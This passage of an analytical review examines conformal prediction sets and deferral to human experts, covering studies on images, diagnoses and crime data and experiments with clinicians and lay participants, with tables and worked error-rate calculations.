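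| | CIFAR-100, no deferral | CIFAR-100, 20% deferred | CIFAR-10H, no deferral | CIFAR-10H, 20% deferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set size, RAPS | 3.75 | 2.36 | 1.91 | 1.49 |
| Set size, APS | 4.61 | 2.93 | 2.83 | 2.13 |
| Set size, LAC | 3.26 | 2.07 | 2.47 | 1.51 |
| System accuracy, one expert | 65.2% | 72.3% | 82.0% | 89.4% |
| System accuracy, vote of several experts | 65.2% | 79.0% | 82.0% | 91.5% |

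The fall in set size has more than one possible cause. The average of 3.75 labels covers all images, while 2.36 leaves out the fifth that were deferred. If deferral had only removed images whose sets averaged 9.3 labels and left every other set unchanged, both averages would be as reported. Babbar and colleagues also compared the two methods on the same non-deferred images, with a 5% limit, and found shorter sets there too. Since they retrained the classifier for each deferral rate, part of that gain may come from training rather than recalibration.

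The CIFAR-10H results allow a rough estimate of how well people did on the deferred images. The classifier was right on 89.0% of the images it kept, so the expert's accuracy on the rest was about

(89.4% − 0.8 × 89.0%) / 0.2 ≈ 91%.

People are right on about 95% of all CIFAR-10H images. The estimate could be off by around four points, but it suggests that the images the system deferred were also harder than average for people. A hospital that assumed its doctors' overall error rate applied to deferred cases might therefore underestimate their errors on those cases by nearly half.

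The same calculation for the vote of several experts gives an accuracy of 103% on CIFAR-100 and 101% on CIFAR-10H. These impossible values are within the margin of error of 100%, but a perfect vote is also unlikely. Babbar and colleagues report one classifier accuracy for both set-ups, although training with a different expert produces a different classifier, and their deferral rates are probably approximate. Small errors in these figures matter because the calculation divides them by 0.2, which makes them five times larger.

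Babbar and colleagues checked coverage on CIFAR-10H over 200 random splits, with a model limit of 5% and a deferral rate of about 20%. Coverage averaged about 95% with and without deferral, and varied slightly more with deferral. They report 8,000 images each for the calibration and test sets, but CIFAR-10H has only 10,000 images, so these sizes cannot be right if the sets are separate.

The classifiers in these tests were trained for only 5 or 10 passes over the data, and Babbar and colleagues deliberately used experts who were better on average than the classifiers. With a stronger classifier, deferring to the expert would have less room to raise accuracy.

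### Sets that a person and a model build together

In the method where the expert proposes labels and the model revises them, ε limits how often the model drops a correct label, and γ limits how often it fails to add a missing one. Noorani and colleagues tested this method in 2025 on images, medical records and numerical predictions.

The images came from ImageNet-16H, which includes several people's answers for each image. Noorani and colleagues used the most common answer, or the two most common, as the human proposal. Each proposal therefore pooled a group's judgment, which is likely to be better than one person's. A fine-tuned image classifier revised the proposals. For comparison, the classifier also produced ordinary conformal sets without the human proposals, calibrated to the same overall coverage.

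The next table shows averages over ten splits. The limits were ε = 5% and γ = 30% for the noisiest images, and ε = 1% and γ = 20% for the clearer ones. The "expected coverage" column gives the value of the earlier formula, h(1 − ε) + (1 − h)(1 − γ), where h is the proposal's own coverage.

| Images and proposal | Proposal's coverage | Expected coverage | Measured coverage | Size of revised set | Size, model alone |
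|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noisiest, two labels | 80.1% | 90.0% | 90.2% | 1.49 | 1.65 |
| Noisiest, one label | 72.5% | 88.1% | 88.2% | 1.36 | 1.48 |
| Clearer, two labels | 96.1% | 98.3% | 98.3% | 1.77 | 2.10 |
| Clearer, one label | 92.6% | 97.6% | 97.6% | 1.43 | 2.27 |

Measured coverage is within 0.2 percentage points of what the two limits imply. This is good evidence that calibration worked, but it is indirect, because a drop rate above its limit and a non-recovery rate below its limit could produce the same coverage.

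The joint sets are smaller than the two-label proposals partly because a list of exactly two labels always contains at least one wrong label, which the model can remove. The comparison with the model alone is fairer. The joint sets do better in every row, but in the third row their size had a standard deviation of 0.44 across splits, more than the 0.33 difference in size. People missed the true label in only 4% of those images, which left few calibration cases for setting the threshold for adding labels.

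For medical records, Noorani and colleagues used DDXPlus, a collection of synthetic patients. No doctor took part, and the human proposal was the top one or two diagnoses from a ranked list that a rule-based system had produced for each patient. The probabilities came from GPT-4o and a stronger language model, which the main text calls GPT-5 and the appendix calls GPT-5-mini, though both report the same figures for it.

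Starting from two-diagnosis proposals that covered 87% of patients, the stronger model produced joint sets that covered 93% with an average of 1.65 diagnoses. Alone, it needed 1.95 diagnoses for the same coverage. GPT-4o's joint sets also reached 93% coverage but averaged 3.14 diagnoses, more than the proposals contained. The proposals helped GPT-4o, the weaker model, most. Alone, it averaged 9.12 diagnoses and covered only 90% of patients.

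The numerical task was to predict the rate of violent crime in American communities. Noorani and colleagues simulated the expert by adding random noise to the true rate and drawing an interval around the result, so the expert had information about the answer that no model could get from the data. With the better of two such experts, joint intervals had 94.8% coverage and were 13% narrower than the model's own intervals at the same coverage. With the worse expert, they had 86.2% coverage and were 4% narrower. These gains show that the method can use outside information when an expert has it, but they don't show how much information real experts would have.

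### Experts and cases that change

The online version of the method adjusts its thresholds after each case. Noorani and colleagues tested it on streams of data that changed in a fixed order. One stream of images started very noisy and became clearer, and another switched to classes that had not appeared in calibration. Patients were ordered from young to old, and communities were ordered by the share of residents in one racial group. In another stream, the human proposals grew from two labels to three.

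In the image tests, the online method kept the drop rate and the non-recovery rate near their limits. With thresholds fixed at the start, the rates drifted away from those limits and did not return. The medical test showed the same pattern. The image results show the two rates separately, unlike the tables for the offline tests.

The switch from two labels to three simulates experts who adapt to the model, but it followed a fixed script regardless of what the model did. The guarantee does not depend on this test, because the proof covers experts who react to the model. The test does not show how large the sets would become if an expert learned to rely on the model and stopped proposing labels carefully.

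In 2026, Noorani and colleagues had two language models discuss patients from the DDXPlus dataset over several rounds. GPT-4o-mini played the human. It saw the patient's demographic details and a few symptoms, and it always proposed two diagnoses. DeepSeek-Chat played the assistant and saw other medical evidence but no demographic details, so neither model had the whole record. After each reply, GPT-4o-mini could revise its proposal, ask for clarification or stop.

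The rule against dropping a correct diagnosis applied in every round where the current proposal contained that diagnosis. The violation rates for this rule and the rule on supplying missing diagnoses both settled near their targets, even though GPT-4o-mini chose when to stop and how to revise its proposals.

### What tighter limits cost

The DDXPlus results also show what a user gives up to meet each limit. The next table uses GPT-4o and two-diagnosis proposals, with ε fixed at 1% and a required recovery rate of 1 − γ.

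| Required recovery rate | Joint coverage | Joint set size | GPT-4o alone, coverage | GPT-4o alone, set size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 90% | 2.47 | 88% | 4.57 |
| 45% | 93% | 3.14 | 90% | 9.12 |
| 50% | 93% | 3.41 | 91% | 13.55 |
| 55% | 94% | 3.69 | 93% | 22.41 |

Raising the recovery rate from 30% to 55% adds about 1.2 diagnoses to the joint sets and increases coverage by four points. GPT-4o alone has to add far more diagnoses for a similar gain, because it can cover its worst mistakes only by lengthening the list for every patient. In the joint system, the threshold for labels outside the proposal can stay strict because the proposal already covers most patients.

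Protecting the expert's correct proposals enlarges the prediction sets less when the model is good. Lowering ε from 2% to 1% enlarged the sets from 1.27 to 1.36 diagnoses with the stronger language model, one-diagnosis proposals and a 55% recovery rate. In the crime data, raising ε from 10% to 15% for the worse expert made the intervals 14% narrower but lowered coverage from 86.2% to 82.5%.

Straitouri and colleagues found that when an expert must choose from the model's set, the most accurate thresholds can exceed a strict harm limit. In the simulated conversations, however, tightening either limit improved the final decisions. GPT-4o-mini abandoned correct first guesses less often when the limit on dropping correct diagnoses was tighter, and it recovered from wrong first guesses more often when the limit on failing to supply missing diagnoses was tighter. GPT-4o-mini always gave two diagnoses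 in its final answer and did not have to choose them from the assistant's set, so it could not benefit from a short set as an expert restricted to that set can.

### What simulated and recorded answers can test

A simulated expert helps check the statistics because the researcher knows the true error rate. The hardest case for a procedure is an expert whose error rate is just above the limit at every threshold. A researcher can simulate thousands of calibration sets for such an expert and count how often the procedure certifies a threshold, which should happen in at most a fraction δ of them. This test would have exposed both weak points in Babbar's calibration.

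It also avoids the noise of a test set. If an expert's true error rate is 4%, a setting with a 5% limit is safe, but the observed rate would exceed 5% in about 18% of test samples of 200 deferred cases. Someone comparing that 18% with δ = 0.1 might wrongly conclude that the guarantee had failed.

Recorded human answers, unlike simulated ones, can show whether a deferral rule finds cases that suit real experts, because recorded answers preserve the link between which cases people find hard and which cases classifiers find hard. Recorded answers such as those in CIFAR-10H also fit deferral well, because the people who labelled the images did so without a prediction set, just as an expert answers a deferred case.

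A researcher could run the full paired test on those recorded answers. With 1,000 deferred calibration images and the 91% accuracy estimated above, the exact p-value for a human limit of 10% would be about 0.16, so even a single threshold pair would fail at δ = 0.1. A grid of 50 pairs with a Bonferroni correction would need far more images. A human limit of 5% would be unattainable at that deferral rate.

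Recorded answers are of little use when the system shows the expert something before the expert decides. An answer given without a prediction set does not show which label the expert would have picked from one, and a recorded proposal does not show how the expert would have responded to an assistant's argument. A language model can stand in for the expert and respond, but it may abandon a correct diagnosis more or less readily than a doctor would.

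## Experiments with human participants

A clinic that uses a doctor's unaided answers to certify a limit on the human risk assumes the doctor will handle deferred cases the same way once the system is running. Experiments with recruited participants can test this assumption. They can also show how people choose from a prediction set and how often they follow a set that omits the true label.

### Clinicians who know that the model has deferred

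In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall but Increases False Negatives*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) tested the assumption on 259 clinicians in nine US states. They registered their hypotheses and analysis before collecting data. The clinicians read the records of patients with acute respiratory failure, which can result from pneumonia, heart failure, chronic obstructive pulmonary disease or any combination of these. Each condition has its own standard treatment, so every patient required three decisions. A model scored each condition from 0 to 100.

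Each clinician treated nine patients, the first three without the model. For the other six, the researchers randomly assigned 125 clinicians to see all the model's scores and 134 to see only some of them. When a score was withheld, the screen showed the message "the model defers to you". Clinicians in the second group first had to confirm they understood that a deferral did not indicate whether the patient had the condition.

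The researchers used the true diagnoses to decide which scores to withhold. They withheld every wrong score and a few correct ones, so that about 11% of the withheld scores were correct. No real deferral rule could be this accurate, so the experiment measures how people react to deferral under a nearly ideal rule.

Clinicians working alone made the right treatment decision 62% of the time on the conditions for which this rule would withhold a score. When they saw the model's scores for these conditions, they were right 50% of the time. Showing a deferral message instead of a score recovered part of the loss. However, clinicians who saw the message left patients untreated significantly more often than clinicians without any model, and the effect was strongest among those who had never used AI in their practice. Jabbour and colleagues note that undertreating this illness may do more harm than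 overtreating it.

The comparison with unaided decisions is weaker than the comparison between the two groups. Clinicians always made the unaided decisions first, so tiredness or practice could explain part of the change. They also saw the model's scores for the patient's other conditions. A high score for heart failure might have seemed to explain the symptoms, making a clinician less likely to treat the pneumonia on which the model had deferred. This could not happen in a skin clinic where each photograph has one diagnosis and the model defers the whole case.

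An earlier experiment, *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (Bondi, Koster and colleagues, 2022), used a model with a single output, which the system either showed or withheld. According to Babbar and colleagues, it found that a wrong prediction can lead people into errors they would not make if the system deferred. Both experiments therefore support deferring over showing a wrong answer. The newer one also found that a deferred case can differ from a case handled without a system.

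Answers an expert gives without the system may not be exchangeable with answers given inside it. Suppose a clinic defers 200 patients, of whom 100 need treatment. Without the system, the doctor fails to treat 4 of those 100 and needlessly treats 6 of the others, so the human error rate R_H is 5%. If the deferral message causes the doctor to miss 8 patients instead of 4, and needless treatments stay at 6, R_H rises to 7%, and a human bound based on the unaided answers may fail.

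The bound can also hold while patients fare worse. If the message doubles the number of ill patients left untreated to 8 but lowers the number treated needlessly to 2, R_H is still 5%. A separate binomial test on the patients who need treatment would detect this.

The clinic can avoid the mismatch by showing the deferral message when it collects calibration answers. But doctors' reactions may depend on how often they see the message. They may treat it as a warning if it appears for one patient in fifty, but soon stop noticing it if it appears for every third patient.

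### What a set adds to unaided judgment

Cresswell, Sui and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making*, ran a preregistered randomised trial of conformal sets with 450 paid participants from the general public. Each participant did one of three tasks: naming an object in a photograph shown for 0.22 seconds, naming the emotion in an online comment, or saying what kind of thing a name in a sentence referred to. For each task, 50 people worked without help, 50 saw the model's top three labels, and 50 saw a conformal set. People in the two assisted groups also saw the coverage rate of their sets and could choose labels outside them.

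The researchers first measured how often the top three labels included the correct label in the calibration data, then calibrated the conformal sets to include it at the same rate. This separates the effect of coverage from the effect of varying the set size with the model's uncertainty. In the table, d is the difference in average accuracy divided by the standard deviation of participants' scores.

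| Task | Model's top label correct | Conformal coverage | Average set size | Conformal sets against no help | Conformal sets against top three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | 83.3% | 94.1% | 1.68 | d = 0.8 | d = 0.5 |
| Emotions | 67.2% | 91.8% | 2.49 | d = 1.0 | d = 0.4 |
| Names | 91.1% | 98.2% | 1.82 | d = 1.0 | d = 0.7 |

All six differences are statistically significant. On the test data, the conformal sets had slightly lower coverage than the top three labels in every task, so coverage cannot explain why the conformal sets helped more. They were shorter on average, and participants could judge from their length how certain the model was. The improvement was largest for sets with a single label. The time saved by using sets was statistically significant only in the task with names.

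In the emotion task, human error far exceeded miscoverage. Participants who saw conformal sets were right 59.1% of the time, compared with 55.4% for those who saw three labels. The conformal sets omitted the true emotion for about 8% of comments, but participants who saw them were wrong on about 41%, so at least 33% of their answers were wrong even though the set contained the right one. The model's top label alone would have been more accurate than these participants, and the same was true in the task with names. People did better than the model only in the object task, where they did so even without help.

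In another test on emotions, 50 different people saw larger sets, with an average of 2.77 labels, and their accuracy was 56.9%. The drop of about two points could be chance, since each group's average accuracy has a standard error of more than one point. But accuracy for sets of a given size was similar in the two groups, and the group with larger sets saw fewer sets with one label, which people use best.

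People working without help also did worse on the cases where the model produced larger sets. This is further evidence that, if a rule defers the cases with the largest sets, we should expect R_H to be higher than people's overall error rate.

In the three tasks, participants chose a label from the conformal set 95%, 92% and 99% of the time, close to the sets' stated coverage of 94%, 92% and 98%. Cresswell and colleagues suggest that sets of varying size may help people judge when to trust them, but these averages alone do not establish this. In the task where both figures were 92%, a person could have followed the set every time it omitted the correct label and rejected it only when it contained the correct label. Participants also learned the correct answer after every trial, which helps them learn when to trust the sets, whereas doctors rarely get feedback so quickly.

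Babbar and colleagues compared sets with single predictions in a much smaller study. Two groups of 15 people labelled the same 18 CIFAR-100 images. One group saw the model's most probable label and the other saw a conformal set. Both groups were right 76% of the time, but the group with sets reported more trust in the model (8.0 versus 5.9 on a scale from 1 to 10). That group also found the predictions more useful, especially on images that were hard for the model.

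The researchers selected the images so that the single label was wrong on six of them and correct on the rest, while the set always contained the true label. The sets therefore had 100% coverage, although the screen stated 90%, and participants who saw them never had a reason to distrust them. Those participants were still wrong 24% of the time, and none of their errors came from a set that missed the true label. With 15 people per group, the study could have missed a difference in accuracy of a few percentage points.

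Hullman and colleagues describe a larger labelling task, from a 2024 study by Zhang and colleagues, in which participants chose among about 1,000 labels. Sets had their biggest advantage over a list of top labels with scores when the images were unlike the training data, but even then accuracy differed by only four percentage points. (The printed citation for this figure names a 2012 paper, apparently by mistake.) The study also suggests that people sometimes pick a label outside the set that resembles one in it, as when someone who sees "wolf" in the set answers "husky". A set that omits the true label can therefore still point a person towards it, and an analysis that only checks whether the set contains the true label would miss this effect.

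### When the set is wrong

In a second study, Babbar and colleagues compared a system that defers some images with one that always shows a conformal set. Thirty participants used each system to label 15 images. The system with deferral showed smaller sets for 12 images and deferred the other three. Participants were right 76% of the time with this system and 67% with sets alone, and they trusted the system with deferral more.

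For the deferred images, participants read that the classifier was very unsure and was withholding its predictions to avoid misleading them. The group shown only sets read instead that the classifier was 90% sure the set contained the true answer, but all three sets omitted it.

Babbar and colleagues measured bias, which they define as the share of answers that are wrong and appear in the displayed set. It was 93% for the three images whose sets held only wrong labels. With 30 people and three images, that is 84 of 90 answers.

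This figure overstates how far the sets misled people, because the images were hard without them too. Participants using the system with deferral were right on 88% of the other 12 images and on 76% of all 15, so they were right on about

(15 × 0.76 − 12 × 0.88) / 3 = 28%

of the deferred ones. People who saw the wrong sets were right at most 7% of the time. The sets thus cost roughly 20 percentage points of accuracy, but most participants would have been wrong anyway. For these three images, R_H was about 72%. Deferral improved on a misleading set, yet no hospital would accept that error rate as a human limit.

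The bias measure is also informative for the 12 other images, where both versions showed a set containing the true label. With the ordinary sets, people were wrong 19% of the time, and nearly all of their wrong answers came from the set. The smaller sets offered fewer wrong labels, and people were wrong 12% of the time. About half of those wrong answers came from outside the set, even though it contained the true label.

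The researchers chose all 15 images in a way that favoured deferral. They drew the 12 images with sets only from those where training with deferral had made the set smaller and both sets contained the true label. They drew the three deferred images only from those where the ordinary set omitted the true label. This excluded images on which deferral took away a helpful set or made a set larger. As Cresswell and colleagues point out, such selection breaks exchangeability, so the coverage guarantee no longer applies to the images that participants saw. In the group with sets alone, coverage was 12 out of 15, or 80%, instead of the stated 90%. The nine-point gain shows that deferral can help on images like these, but it does not estimate the average benefit of deferral.

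Cresswell and colleagues drew their test cases at random and still found that a weak model can make people less accurate. In several object classes where the model did badly, including bandages, batteries and buckets, participants with conformal sets were less accurate than those without help. In other classes, such as backpacks and candles, participants with sets did better than both unaided participants and the model alone. The average gain therefore hides losses in particular classes, which a separate test for each class could detect.

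### Restricting people to the set

A system can stop people from rejecting a correct set by allowing only answers from the set. *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets* (Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez, 2023) tested this strict rule against a lenient one that added the option "Other" for labels outside the set. In the study, 2,751 participants gave 194,407 answers about 1,200 noisy images in 16 categories. For each image, the questionnaires covered every set the classifier could produce at any threshold, so the researchers could compute accuracy at each threshold directly from people's answers.

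The strict rule gave higher accuracy at every competitive threshold, even though the lenient rule lets people correct a set that omits the true label. If coverage is 92%, people can make that correction on only 80 of 1,000 images. On the other 920, the set contains the true label, so leaving it is a mistake. The result implies that, under the lenient rule, participants lost more accuracy on images whose sets contained the true label than they gained on the others.

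It is not known whether doctors would behave the same way. Participants working alone were right 76% of the time and the classifier 84.8% of the time, so their reasons for overruling it were often poor. They also saw only the image, as the classifier did. A doctor who has examined the patient may have better reasons to reject a set. The experiment is good evidence for the strict rule when the model is more accurate than the person, but weaker evidence about experts who know things the model does not.

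The study also tested a way to find the best threshold without asking people about every possible set. The method relies on counterfactual monotonicity, under which one answer determines the outcome at many thresholds. If a participant picks the true label from a set, the same participant would also be right with every smaller set that contains that label and wrong with every set that omits it. If the participant picks a wrong label from a set that contains the true one, they would also be wrong with every larger set. If the set omits the true label, every smaller set omits it too.

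The method begins with the middle threshold, so each answer settles at least half of the remaining thresholds. With 120 calibration images there are 120 thresholds, and about seven answers settle them all. The method then drops thresholds that are clearly worse than another and repeats the process with the rest. Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez evaluate it by regret, the expected number of correct answers lost by trying thresholds other than the best one. The upper bound on regret grows with the square root of the number of thresholds for a standard search, but only with the square root of that number's logarithm for this method. For 120 thresholds, these factors are about 11 and 2.2, ignoring constants.

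In the experiment, the method led to higher accuracy than choosing the threshold with a model of how people pick labels. The method searches for the most accurate threshold but does not guarantee a limit on errors. A clinic could use it to find one promising threshold and then run the exact binomial test only at that threshold, using new answers.

Participants' answers supported the weaker, interventional version of monotonicity, except on very easy images. The search also performed well, which suggests any violations of the stronger version were too small to seriously impair it. In simulations, its performance declined gradually as the researchers added violations.

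Straitouri and colleagues used the same answers to study counterfactual harm. Assuming counterfactual monotonicity, they estimated that every threshold caused some harm unless the set listed all 16 categories.

### Whether coverage is the right target

Hullman and colleagues argued in 2025 that coverage may be the wrong property to guarantee when a person makes the decision. A doctor who knows the true probability of each diagnosis, and how harmful each mistake would be, can work out which action has the lowest expected harm. A prediction set does not allow this, because it does not show which of its labels are more probable.

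Suppose that reassuring a patient has a loss of 100 if the patient has melanoma and 0 if the mole is benign, while a biopsy has a loss of 5 either way. If the chance of melanoma is 2%, reassurance has an expected loss of 2, so it is the better choice. If the chance is 20%, its expected loss is 20, so the doctor should order a biopsy. With a low enough λ_S, both patients would get the same set of two diagnoses, and a doctor who looked only at the set would have to treat them alike.

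A second objection is that the coverage guarantee averages over patients without regard to any information the doctor has that the model lacks. Hospitals keep doctors in charge partly because they expect them to have such information. Hullman and colleagues suggest that developers reverse the usual priorities by first requiring a minimum level of usefulness and then maximizing coverage.

Hullman and colleagues discuss the main argument for coverage, which comes from Kiyani and colleagues (2025). If a decision maker knows only the set and its coverage, and wants protection against the worst distribution of outcomes compatible with them, the best policy is to choose the action with the smallest worst-case loss over the labels in the set. In the example, the doctor orders a biopsy for both patients. Because the set contains the true label with probability at least 1 − α_M, coverage limits the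 share of patients whose actual loss exceeds this worst-case loss to α_M on average.

The disagreement is therefore largely about what the doctor wants to minimise. A hospital that worries mostly about rare disasters has good reason to ask for coverage. But coverage alone does not ensure the lowest average loss, and the caution it brings leads to extra biopsies for patients with a 2% risk. Hullman and colleagues accept that such caution may be reasonable in medicine. However, a doctor who has examined the patient has information that the prediction set does not reflect, so the result does not show that following the set alone is best for that doctor.

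The experiments mostly support the criticism. Cresswell and colleagues held coverage nearly constant and still found differences in accuracy. In the first study by Babbar and colleagues, people were wrong 24% of the time even though the sets always contained the correct answer. Hullman and colleagues observe that most experiments have found fairly small differences between sets and other displays. A gain of 3.7 percentage points, like the one in the emotion task, may matter to a hospital with many patients, but choosing a better model or giving doctors more time might achieve more.

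*Conformal Prediction for Long-Tailed Classification* (2025) scores prediction sets by the decisions they would lead to. It simulates an expert, who is right whenever the set contains the true label, and a guesser, who picks a label from the set at random. The expert's accuracy on each class equals the coverage of that class, whereas the guesser is less likely to be right with a larger set, even if it contains the true label. On collections of plant and animal photographs, one change to the conformal score raised accuracy for the classes where it had been lowest, with only a slight loss for those where it had been highest. Real people probably fall somewhere between the expert and the guesser, so considering both gives a developer some idea of how much the result depends on the user.

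Hullman and colleagues also object to judging decisions by whether they turned out to be right. A doctor may correctly judge melanoma the most probable diagnosis and then learn that the patient has psoriasis. This counts as an error under the human limit α_H. The problem is smaller over many patients, because a doctor who always names the most probable diagnosis has the lowest expected error rate possible with the available information. A more serious problem is that some errors do more harm than others, which a clinic can address with a loss that gives missed melanomas more weight.

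### Evidence from deployed systems

Straitouri and colleagues mention a Google tool that uses a patient's history and photographs to suggest several possible skin conditions. In a study by Jain and colleagues (2021), physicians and nurses who used the tool improved their diagnoses in one of every eight to ten cases. This is evidence that sets of suggestions can help professionals with realistic cases. However, this average gain doesn't show how often the final diagnoses were wrong, or how often the tool led clinicians to replace a correct diagnosis with a wrong one. Straitouri and colleagues do not mention any guaranteed limit on the clinicians' errors.

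None of the participant studies by Jabbour, Cresswell, Babbar, Straitouri and their colleagues followed a deployed system with a limit on human error, and none certified such a limit in advance and then counted the errors of people using the system on new cases. The studies provide evidence about the assumptions behind such a limit, but the limit itself still needs to be tested this way.

A hospital could carry out the test by following up its deferred patients. If the certified limit were 5%, the hospital might decide beforehand to check the first 200. If the doctor's true error rate were exactly 5%, the doctor would make ten errors on average, and 16 or more only about 4% of the time. A count that high would be good evidence that doctors answer deferred cases less accurately in practice than they did during calibration, or that the calibration sample was unlucky. The hospital would need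 a reliable diagnosis for all 200 patients, including those the doctor sent home.
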